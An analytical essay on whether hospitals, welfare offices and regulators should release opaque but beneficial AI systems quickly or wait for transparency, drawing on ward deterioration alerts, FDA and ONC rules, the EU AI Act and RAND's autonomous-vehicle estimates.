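# Releasing beneficial AI quickly or delaying it for transparency, and sorting decisions by the cost of error

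## What has to be decided, and the terms of the debate

Transparency in artificial intelligence is the degree to which people can find out how a system came about, how it works and why it gave a particular output. Many accurate systems offer little of it because they learn their rules from data, and those rules can contain too many numbers for anyone to read through. A hospital, bank or welfare office that wants to use such a system must decide whether to start now or wait for its makers to supply more information. A transparency gate is a rule that makes release depend on specified information of this kind. People who favour gates point to errors that nobody notices until they have done damage. Critics point to the harm that a sound system would have prevented during the delay.

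### A hospital with four options

Suppose a hospital can switch on a new alert next Monday. The software reads every ward patient's electronic record once an hour and warns a nurse when it predicts clinical deterioration, a sudden worsening that raises the patient's short-term risk of death or serious harm. Deterioration occurs in about 2 per cent of US hospital admissions according to *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*, and in up to 5 per cent according to Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. The vendor has tested the alert elsewhere and reports good results, but it has not disclosed what records the model learned from or how the model weighs a patient's readings. In six months it will deliver full documentation and a tool that shows,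 for each warning, which readings raised the predicted risk.

If the hospital releases the alert now, its patients and nurses will suffer from any flaws in it. Edelson and colleagues write that an alert that misses deteriorating patients can give staff a false sense of security, and that one that fires too often takes nurses and intensive-care beds away from people who need them. If the hospital waits, the alert can't help patients who get worse unnoticed during those six months and whom it would have caught. Nobody will be able to identify these patients, because a death that the alert would have prevented looks like any other death on a ward. Managers may therefore have more to fear from releasing the alert, since a death that follows a bad alert leaves a log entry and perhaps leads to a lawsuit, even where waiting does more harm.

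The hospital could also release the alert with limits, such as using it on only two of its ten wards, or only as a prompt for a senior nurse who examines the patient before anyone acts. The alert's mistakes would then affect fewer people, but the other wards would keep waiting and staff would have to run two procedures at once. A stricter limit is to run the software silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. This protects patients from bad alerts, but they get no benefit from the software during that time. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers a study in which Winslow and colleagues did this for ten months before they let staff see any alerts.

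The hospital could also refuse the product for good. Future patients would then lose any benefit from it, and the hospital could use the money and the nurses' attention for something else. Refusal is the right choice if the alert does no better than the nurses already do, and more paperwork would not improve the alert.

After a six-month wait, the vendor would provide documentation and an explanation tool but no new trial, so the value of waiting depends on what the documentation and tool can reveal.

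### Three things called transparency

Transparency is the most widely cited principle in AI ethics, as Smith, Chopra and colleagues note in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), but there is little agreement on what it means. Related terms also get confused. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) was corrected after publication because it had credited an earlier writer with making "explainability" the umbrella term when he had used "interpretability". The definitions in *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) are adequate for distinguishing three separate concepts.

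Documentation consists of disclosed facts about how developers built, tested and maintain a system. It often takes the form of a model card, a short statement of what a model is for and how its makers trained it. The hospital could learn from good documentation that, for example, the vendor had tested the alert only on surgical patients or that nobody had updated it for three years, but not why the alert fired for the man in bed 12. The quality of documentation also depends on how much effort developers put into it, and Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often missing. Their own survey of 400 people about generative AI found that 76 per cent of those who build such systems knew of model cards, compared with 32 per cent of ordinary users.

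An explanation is an account of why a system gave one particular output. Usually a second method produces it afterwards by approximating the system. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that if the approximation were perfect, nobody would need the original model. An approximation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the outputs match, the approximation may use different factors from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation can use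 race to reproduce scores that COMPAS may have computed without it.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation without a second method to explain it. Hospitals have for years used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, which adds up points for a patient's vital signs. A nurse can work it out on paper. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has 130-odd inputs.

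Being able to read a model's calculation does not establish why the pattern behind it holds. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that two incompatible accounts of the world can fit the same records equally well, and that more records of the same kind will not separate them. CONCERN, a ward alert that Columbia University Irving Medical Center describes in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, computes its hourly score from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Someone who could read every line of it would learn that the nurses were worried, but not what was wrong with the patient. A readable model also does not show a doctor what to do next. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) says such models make the machine's decision understandable but give no help in finding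 other options or weighing trade-offs.

How much each of the three is worth depends on who is asking. In the hospital's case it comes out roughly as follows.

| | Documentation | Explanation | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whom the vendor tested the alert on, and who repairs faults | Little from one case; many cases together may show a pattern | The rule itself, open to inspection line by line |
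| Buyer (the hospital) | Whether the test patients resemble its own, and how many false alarms to expect | A preview of what staff will see, with no measure of accuracy | A score it can recompute on its own past records |
| Operator (the nurse) | Limits of use, such as "not for patients under 18" | Which readings probably raised this score | A sum to check by hand, where a mistyped reading shows up |
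| Affected person (the patient) | That an alert is in use at all | A reason in plain words, which the patient can dispute | Proof that a wrong fact changed the result, if someone walks through it |

There is some evidence that what people want shifts with their position in this way. When Smith and colleagues asked builders to choose between models, as a buyer does, the share who put at least one governance item (such as audits, training data or public documentation) in their top three rose from 56 to 77 per cent. Among ordinary users, 44 per cent wanted to know the system's limits of use when they imagined asking a health question, compared with 12 per cent when they imagined asking a trivial one.

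How much the hospital can achieve in its six months depends partly on why the model is opaque. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. A vendor can end secrecy by publishing the model, but complexity is harder to remove. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that almost any system trained on large datasets is opaque in principle, to its developers as much as to its users. Even when a model's internal numbers are public, nobody yet has a dependable way to verify that it contains no dangerous mechanism, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026).

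### Transparency and tested performance

None of the three is evidence that a system works. Edelson and colleagues compared six deterioration scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a score ranks a patient who is about to deteriorate above one who is not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also set each score's threshold for moderate risk to catch roughly half of the cases, and counted how many of the warnings were right.

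| Score | Can outsiders follow the calculation? | AUROC | Warnings followed by deterioration within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (machine learning) | No | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | Yes | 0.831 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Yes | 0.829 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | No | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | No | 0.808 | 6.3% |
| MEWS, an older points score | Yes | 0.757 | 8.2% |

An opaque model has the highest AUROC by a wide margin, and MEWS, which is fully public, has the lowest. (MEWS looks better than it should in the final column because its threshold caught fewer of the cases.) Between them, a score that a nurse can add up on paper beats two commercial products. One of these is the index from Epic, whose record systems covered 48 per cent of US acute-care hospital beds in 2022. A hospital could have ended up with a weaker tool by choosing on transparency alone (MEWS) or by trusting in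 sophistication (Epic's index). One weakness of the study is that its authors' affiliations include AgileMD, which obtained clearance for eCART from the US Food and Drug Administration.

The table does not refute Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to its model type and partly to dozens of extra inputs, especially trends over the previous 24 hours. An interpretable model could also use many of those inputs, but none of the three public scores in the comparison did.

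eCART and the Epic index also differ in a way that the word "opaque" hides. eCART's developers published a validation study, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. Epic had published no such study of its index by 2024, and *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* adds that the company had not made its structure, parameters or training public. So one kind of documentation, the report of test results, does bear directly on performance, and a gate could demand that report without demanding that anyone understand the model. This is close to the position of Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) he observes that doctors do not fully know how most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs work, and prescribe them because randomised trials convinced the profession that they help.

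The comparison with drugs makes the software look better tested than it is, though. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, but most tests of ward alerts measure whether the prediction came true. Mukundan and colleagues insist that an accurate forecast does not show that acting on it improves anything. Even accuracy is rarely tested after installation. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* counts 14 deployed systems from an earlier review, with accuracy in use reported for only one.

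### Opaque errors and the human baseline

An error is opaque if, when it occurs, the people using the system cannot see that the output is wrong or cannot see why. The ward alert can produce both kinds. When it fires for a healthy patient, the nurse can see that it was wrong but not why, so she cannot tell which patient it will be wrong about next. When it fails to fire for a patient who is getting worse, she cannot see the error until he collapses. Opaque errors can also come from the input data rather than the model. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of COMPAS's inputs, more than half of all defendants' forms will contain at least one mistake (about 73 per cent, if the mistakes are independent). No one who reads the final score can spot these mistakes.

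People make errors of this kind as well, so both sides of the debate need the human baseline, which is the performance of the people or procedure that the system would replace or assist. Those who want early release need it to show that the present arrangement is worse than the alert. They have evidence for this, since deterioration on general wards often goes unnoticed for long periods, according to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, largely because detection depends on individual bedside staff raising the alarm. The baseline is not transparent either. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) report in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses often recognise a failing patient by intuition before they can put it into words.

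Those who want to wait need the baseline for the opposite purpose. The alert has to improve on what experienced nurses already do, and a high AUROC does not show that it does, because the patients it flags may be the ones the nurses were already watching. Edelson and colleagues concede that nobody knows how often this happens with the six scores they tested.

Measuring the baseline is hard, and a poor choice of comparison can decide the result. The cleanest method is to assign the alert to wards at random. In the CONCERN trial, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, 0.55 per cent of patients died in units with the alert and 0.95 per cent in units without it, among some 60,000 admissions. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) instead compares death rates at the same hospital before and after the alert arrived. Outside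 palliative care, 2.1 per cent of patients died before and 1.6 per cent after, but the difference also reflects anything else that changed in those years. In the study by Winslow and colleagues, deaths also fell among patients for whom no alert had fired, which suggests that such changes can affect the result.

The baseline in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* is even worse. Its "usual care" group consisted of patients whose alerts staff had not followed up within 24 hours. Those patients may have looked well enough to leave alone, or their wards may have been too busy to respond, and these possibilities bias the result in opposite directions.

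### Life-critical, non-critical, and a stopped payment

How much this matters depends on what an error does. A decision is life-critical if an error can kill or seriously injure someone before anyone can correct it, and non-critical if people can correct an error without lasting harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) draws a similar line at irreparable harm, and notes that the field developed on applications where errors did not cause such harm, such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. The labels fit errors better than products. For the ward alert, a missed deterioration is life-critical, while a false alarm usually takes five minutes of a nurse's time.

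Many decisions fit neither label. In another invented case, a welfare office's software matches a woman's record with a stranger's wages, concludes that she has undeclared income, and stops her benefit. She appeals, and seven weeks later the office restores the payment with full arrears. Nobody has died, and the office's accounts no longer show the error. But by then she has missed two rent payments, borrowed at a very high interest rate and received notice to leave her flat, and the arrears do not restore her tenancy. The same error might have caused a claimant with savings nothing worse than a few angry phone calls, while one who was rationing insulin might have ended up in hospital. The severity depends on the person's reserves and on how long the correction takes, and the software's designers cannot tell either from the decision alone. Schemes that sort decisions into more than two tiers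 try to account for such cases.

The stopped payment also calls for a different kind of transparency from the ward alert. Shah thinks testing is enough for most medical predictions but would have the law require a causal explanation wherever software automatically denies people loans, housing or health care programmes. One line naming the employer whose wages the office had counted would have let this claimant see the mistake on the first day. Even a thorough model card would not have included that line, because it would not cover her individual case.

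## How a transparency requirement decides what may be released

The documentation the hospital's vendor promises in six months would matter more if the law attached consequences to it, as three legal designs do. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can check the basis of its advice. Another American rule required developers to supply a model card with predictive tools in patient-record software, until the government repealed it in October 2026. The European Union's AI Act makes disclosure a condition for selling high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed when this takes effect.

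| | FDA exemption (US) | Model card (US) | AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | AI Act, Article 86 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The basis of each recommendation, and how the developer built and tested the software | 31 facts about the tool | Instructions for use, with accuracy, limits and known risks | The system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements |
| Recipient | The clinician | Users of the record software | The organisation that uses the system | The person whom the decision affects |
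| Timing | From the first sale, and again with each recommendation | From January 2025 until 28 December 2026 | Before the system goes on the market | After the decision, on request |
| Consequence of silence | The software counts as a device | The record software cannot hold its certificate | The seller may not lawfully sell the system, and risks a fine | A complaint to the authorities, with penalties that each country sets |

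### An exemption that developers earn by disclosure

Congress created the American exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets the law in its guidance for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. Second, it must work from ordinary medical information such as test results and treatment guidelines. Third, it must give recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement. Fourth, the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

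This last criterion makes transparency a substitute for official review. A doctor who can check each piece of advice does the checking that the agency would otherwise have done. Software that fails the criterion is still legal, but it remains a device, so its developer has to satisfy the device rules, which for many products include clearance before sale.

For software to pass, its developer should state what it is for, which patients it suits and what inputs it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or corrupted data. FDA asks for this documentation, and for something close to an explanation, however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. It does not require an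 interpretable model, so a secret and complicated one can qualify.

Two of the agency's examples show that disclosure can decide whether a tool is regulated as a device. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, and neither is for urgent use. The chemotherapy tool is exempt because it identifies the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device. A third tool, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is also a device, because doctors cannot see which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove a recommendation. The agency gives no accuracy figure for any of the three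 tools. The criterion sets no minimum accuracy either, so the developer of the depression tool could make it exempt by disclosing more, without improving its advice.

#### Urgent decisions

Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption through disclosure. Until January 2026, the FDA addressed urgency under the third criterion, which distinguishes advising a clinician from directing one. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency then moved the limit on urgent software to its discussion of the fourth criterion, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency also moved its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without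 adequate checking, to the fourth criterion. The agency thinks urgency worsens this bias because the user cannot consider anything else.

The move was untidy, and an analysis in the National Law Review found a passage that still tied urgency to the third criterion. The agency deleted a stray reference when it reissued the guidance on 29 January, but in many of its examples, urgent software still fails "Criterion 3 or 4". Covington concludes that the overall approach is the same as before, so few products will change regulatory status. The new reasoning still matters because in it the agency concedes that information protects a patient only if somebody has time to use it.

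The ward alert is clearly subject to device regulation. FDA lists software as a device if it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration and alerts a professional, and it treats sepsis alarms the same way. The vendor's documentation and explanation tool would therefore not exempt the alert, however good they were. The same seems to be true of software that computes NEWS and sounds an alarm, even though a nurse can check the calculation on paper.

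Other cases are harder to place because the agency has not defined "time-critical". Software that estimates a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event can stay outside active regulation, but software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours is a device, as is a tool that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure. The agency does not say where predictions about the next week or month fall, so developers have a reason to describe a product as a planning aid.

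#### Who checks that the advice is reviewable

The developer makes the initial judgement about whether its software qualifies for the exemption, and an exempt product needs no device clearance. A developer can claim that clinicians are able to review the software's advice even though nobody has tested whether they can. FDA says only that developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases". A suitable test would give doctors a mixture of sound and faulty recommendations, along with the disclosed information, and count how many of the faulty ones they caught. Without such a test, the exemption rests on the assumption that doctors who could review the advice will do so competently.

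If exempt software is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health, the US health secretary can bring it back under device regulation by issuing a formal order after a period for public comment. But the secretary would first need evidence of the danger, and exempt software has no regulatory file where that evidence might be found.

The agency has also relaxed the third criterion, under which it used to matter whether software offered a choice of options. Now the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the analysis in the National Law Review, the agency has not explained how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate. This is an odd omission, because a doctor who sees one option has less to compare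 it with.

Exempting software from full review in exchange for transparency still makes sense for much of the software concerned. The exempt examples include reminders that a patient is due a vaccination, warnings that two drugs interact, and notices of duplicate test orders. A doctor can check any of these in a minute against a source she already trusts, so a full review of each would delay useful tools for little gain. The exemption makes less sense as the model behind the advice gets harder to check.

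### The model card and its repeal

The second American design applied to tools inside patient-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for such software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software, however, for a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). In 2024, 99 per cent of hospitals and 91 per cent of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A condition of certification therefore affects almost the whole market.

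From January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give its users 31 "source attributes", which made up the model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, known risks, training data and validation results, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The card set no performance standard, so a developer could report mediocre results and keep its certificate, and the buyer had to judge whether the results were good enough.

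ONC was initially enthusiastic about the cards. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), it told clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!", but a year later it proposed abolishing them.

#### ONC's reasons

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025, rests partly on a presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. ONC also cited developers, who had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to read source attributes while caring for patients. It said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, and that it knew of no case in which the cards had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

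ONC also said that the benefits it had expected were not being realised. When it introduced the rule, it predicted that hospitals with better information would choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. Developers of health record software complained that the rule bound them but not the many other technology companies that sell health AI, and ONC accepted that it had no power to bind everyone. Developers also regarded the requirements as a burden that held back innovation.

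The claim about use is weaker than it sounds. It is based on a lack of published evidence less than a year after the first cards reached hospitals, not on a count of how often people opened them. Hospitals rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a product, so a card could have prevented a bad purchase without any public record of it. The other side hasn't produced a count showing heavy use either. Developers could presumably have answered much of this question from their own software logs. The disappointment over sepsis is also premature, because one year is too short to test a ten-year forecast, although some early sign of better purchasing would have supported ONC's original case.

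#### What repeal saves

Nonalgorithmic reports that the government expects the final rule, HTI-5, to save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the entire rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what model cards cost. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the broader proposal would save more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours per developer, but that estimate also covers much more than model cards.

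Hospitals will probably get little of the money that developers save. ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest it in new technology "rather than directly reduce costs on their end users", according to Legal 500. Hospitals that still want the information will have to negotiate for it in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably get it, but a small rural hospital may lack both the lawyers and the bargaining power.

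#### Objections from hospitals and California

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association, whose member hospitals were among the intended users of the model cards, asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on the cards opposed their removal, and that some commenters thought ONC had the wrong reader in mind. The cards were more useful to the staff who buy software and supervise its safety than to a nurse on a night shift, who was never likely to study one. Those staff could consult the cards before a purchase and use them later to compare the vendor's promises with the tool's results.

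In August 2022, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into the decision tools that hospitals buy. Citing evidence from hospitals, the California Department of Justice (2026) wrote to ONC that many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into vendors' models, and important information was often behind "proprietary walls". Some hospitals had removed race from their data but reported no check on whether this made the results fairer.

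Bonta also argued that repeal would make it harder for hospitals to meet another federal duty. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and a model card is an obvious place to look. He wrote that ONC should improve the cards if clinicians found them difficult. He answered the complaint about unequal treatment by pointing out that certification influences the whole industry, even though ONC cannot regulate every company in it.

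His evidence of demand is less impressive. The California Department of Justice cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents belonged to an organisation that promotes responsible health AI, and it is easy to say that transparency is important. The coalition also placed its own model cards in 36 health systems, which is better evidence that some institutions want them but does not show that anyone decided differently after reading one. The letter also mentions a health AI company that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. A card filled in by such a company could mislead even a careful reader.

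#### What remains

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. It kept 20 of the 34 other criteria it had planned to remove, but still repealed the source attributes and the risk-management duty. Nonalgorithmic reports that one of ONC's final reasons was that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

This leaves a gap between the two agencies. The FDA exempts software from device review if clinicians can review the basis of its advice, and ONC has abolished the duty to publish information about software, partly because it regards safety as the FDA's job. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum requirement for tools outside device review. This is slightly overstated, since a developer that wants the FDA exemption must still let clinicians review the basis of its software's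 advice. But no certification body will now ask to see that information, and buyers no longer have a standard list for checking what is missing.

### Europe's postponed gate

The AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a transparency gate in the strict sense. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If the system can give information that helps explain its output, the instructions must state this too. A provider that does not comply may not put the system on the market and can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

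For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, however, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to confirm before release that users can interpret the output. This is a milder form of the problem with the American exemption, because providers must keep technical documentation that authorities can demand.

Article 86 applies after release, when someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The woman whose benefit stopped could use this right to ask the welfare office to say whose wages it had counted. The office might reply only that its software had detected undeclared income, and the Article's wording leaves unclear whether that would be enough. The Act's main list of fines does not include Article 86, so the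 penalty for a poor answer depends on national law.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would follow to comply were late. That is a fair reason, since a company cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

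But the postponement also gives companies 16 more months to qualify for an exemption. Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppose two companies have similar hiring software and equally poor documentation, and one releases its product on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December. The first can go on selling to private employers without meeting Article 13, while the second may not sell until it complies. A company that expects trouble with its documentation therefore has a reason to release early.

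The exemption also discourages improvement. If a significant change triggers the duties, a provider may prefer to leave an old model as it is or present a large update as a series of small ones. A hospital or employer could then be using a worse system because documenting its replacement would be expensive.

Lawmakers have good reason to exempt existing products, because otherwise everyone using an undocumented system would have to switch it off on the same day, even if it worked well. The 2024 Act limits the exemption for public authorities by giving them until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. But the exemption covers users of a system as well as its suppliers, so a claimant subject to an older welfare system may have to wait until then for her explanation under Article 86. This argument is based on incentives and does not prove that companies have rushed anything to market.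 They would face commercial pressure to release early even without the exemption.

The European failure is easy to see in advance because the dates are known, and lawmakers could set a final deadline for private users too. ONC could have checked whether anyone read the model cards by asking developers for their logs. The weakness of the FDA exemption is harder to detect. When a doctor accepts faulty advice that she could in theory have reviewed, the result looks like an ordinary medical mistake, so nobody has a reason to look for its cause in the software.

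### Disclosing the errors and keeping the model secret

Companies often object that any such rule would reveal their work to competitors. A second objection is that people would game the system, for instance by arranging their finances to suit a formula used to grant loans. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both dangers can be real but think that decision-makers have an interest in exaggerating them. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for another person pursues their own interests instead. In their account, those who build and use decision systems are to varying degrees agents of the public, and secrecy makes it hard for the public to see whose interests a system serves.

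The proposed solution starts with the error profile, which records how often a system errs, in which direction and for which groups. Publishing it shows how the system performs but not how it works, so competitors could not use it to rebuild the model and applicants could not use it to cheat. If the profile shows a strong imbalance, the law would presume that the organisation owes further disclosure, and the organisation would have to justify the pattern or rebut the presumption. This further disclosure could be made to a regulator or court without giving competitors the details. Cofone and Strandburg believe that even the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices can usually be disclosed without harming innovation.

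An invented example shows why such a profile has to give a separate error rate for each kind of case. Suppose a welfare office's software examines 10,000 claims, of which 9,500 are proper and 500 are not. It wrongly stops 190 proper claims and misses ten improper ones, so its error rate is 2 per cent for each kind. It makes 19 times as many errors against claimants only because there are 19 times as many proper claims. Another version wrongly stops 570 proper claims and misses five improper ones, so its error rates are 6 per cent and 1 per cent. Someone may have tuned this version to save money at the claimants' expense, and the office should have to explain the imbalance. A single figure for overall accuracy would hide it, since the second version is right about 94 per cent of the time.

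The comparison of deterioration scores by Edelson and colleagues shows that secret models can be compared without exposing any vendor's method. Any harm to a vendor came from the results. A company may lose sales when buyers learn that its product is worse than a free points-based score, but that is how competition should work, and it would be strange to protect poor performance as a trade secret.

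In a Medicare pilot scheme called WISeR, private vendors use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and they earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that, according to records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests in Texas. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58 per cent of them, which raised the total to 84 per cent. These may not all have been errors by the software, because the vendors may have designed it to pass doubtful cases to people. But given how the vendors earn their money, the pattern is a good reason to ask more questions, and it was found in the records without examining the model itself.

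An error profile is accurate only to the extent that the right answers are known. In Texas the clinicians reviewed the requests that the software had held back, so the figures don't cover treatments that it wrongly approved. A welfare office that counts successful appeals misses everyone who gave up without appealing. If a nurse responds to a correct ward alert and prevents the deterioration, the alert looks false in the records. In small groups, a handful of cases can make an error rate look alarming or reassuring by chance.

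A published profile also describes how the alert performed at the places where it was measured. The hospital could reasonably demand a profile from the vendor before Monday, broken down by age, sex and type of ward, and refuse to buy if the vendor could not provide one. It would still need a silent run to learn how the alert performs on its own patients.

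## Estimating the harm done by waiting

If the ward alert works, some patients will die because the hospital waited six months for documentation. Its managers can estimate how many before they decide:

cost of delay = (harm the new system prevents per case − harm the present arrangement already prevents per case) × cases reached per month × months of delay

Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and the alert works as well as CONCERN, the score that tracks how often nurses check on a patient. NEJM Journal Watch converts the result of CONCERN's trial to one fewer death for every 250 patients. At this hospital that means four fewer deaths a month, so a six-month wait would result in 24 more deaths.

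That figure already subtracts the benefit of usual care, because the comparison units in the trial continued to provide it. Other estimates often omit this subtraction, although hospitals usually have something in place already. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes an American hospital that installed TREWS, a machine-learning alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The hospital already had a simpler sepsis alert, which popped up whenever a patient met fixed criteria. If a new alert brings timely treatment to 80 patients and the old one would have done so for 50 of them, a delay harms only the other 30. In mammography screening, the existing care to subtract may be a reading by a second radiologist.

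### Why slow adoption lowers the figure

The estimate of 24 lives assumes that every ward uses the alert from the first day. If the hospital instead introduces it on a sixth of its wards each month, it would prevent 14 deaths in the first six months. If the hospital spends those six months training staff and then starts using the alert on every ward at once, the delay will have led to 14 deaths. But if it waits and then introduces the alert just as slowly, the delay will lead to ten more deaths over the following six months. Slow adoption therefore reduces the harm from a delay only if the late starter catches up, or if something better soon replaces the product.

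Some adoption never happens. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The CONCERN result reflects how the nurses in that trial responded, and nurses elsewhere may respond less. National estimates also multiply one hospital's result by all the hospitals in a country, even though few early warning scores for septic shock have spread beyond the hospitals where they were developed and are commonly used, as Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) observe in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*.

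### RAND's model of automated vehicles

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made an influential estimate of the harm done by delaying automated cars. They compared US road deaths under rules that would let the cars go on sale once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. Their roughly 500 scenarios varied how fast people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved, how much people drove and how safe ordinary cars became. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios.

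| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | At release |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | After 40 years (2060) | After 30 years (2070) |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. In the short run it did so "in nearly all conditions", according to the full report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

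The first cars contribute very little to this result. If they covered 5 per cent of all miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent 0.5 per cent of road deaths, or about 185 of the 37,000 that occurred in 2016. Cars that covered 80 per cent of miles and were 90 per cent safer would prevent 72 per cent, or more than 26,000 a year. Early release prevents more deaths because very safe cars become common sooner. The 20-year delay postpones the 80 per cent mark by only ten years, on the assumption that people buy proven cars faster.

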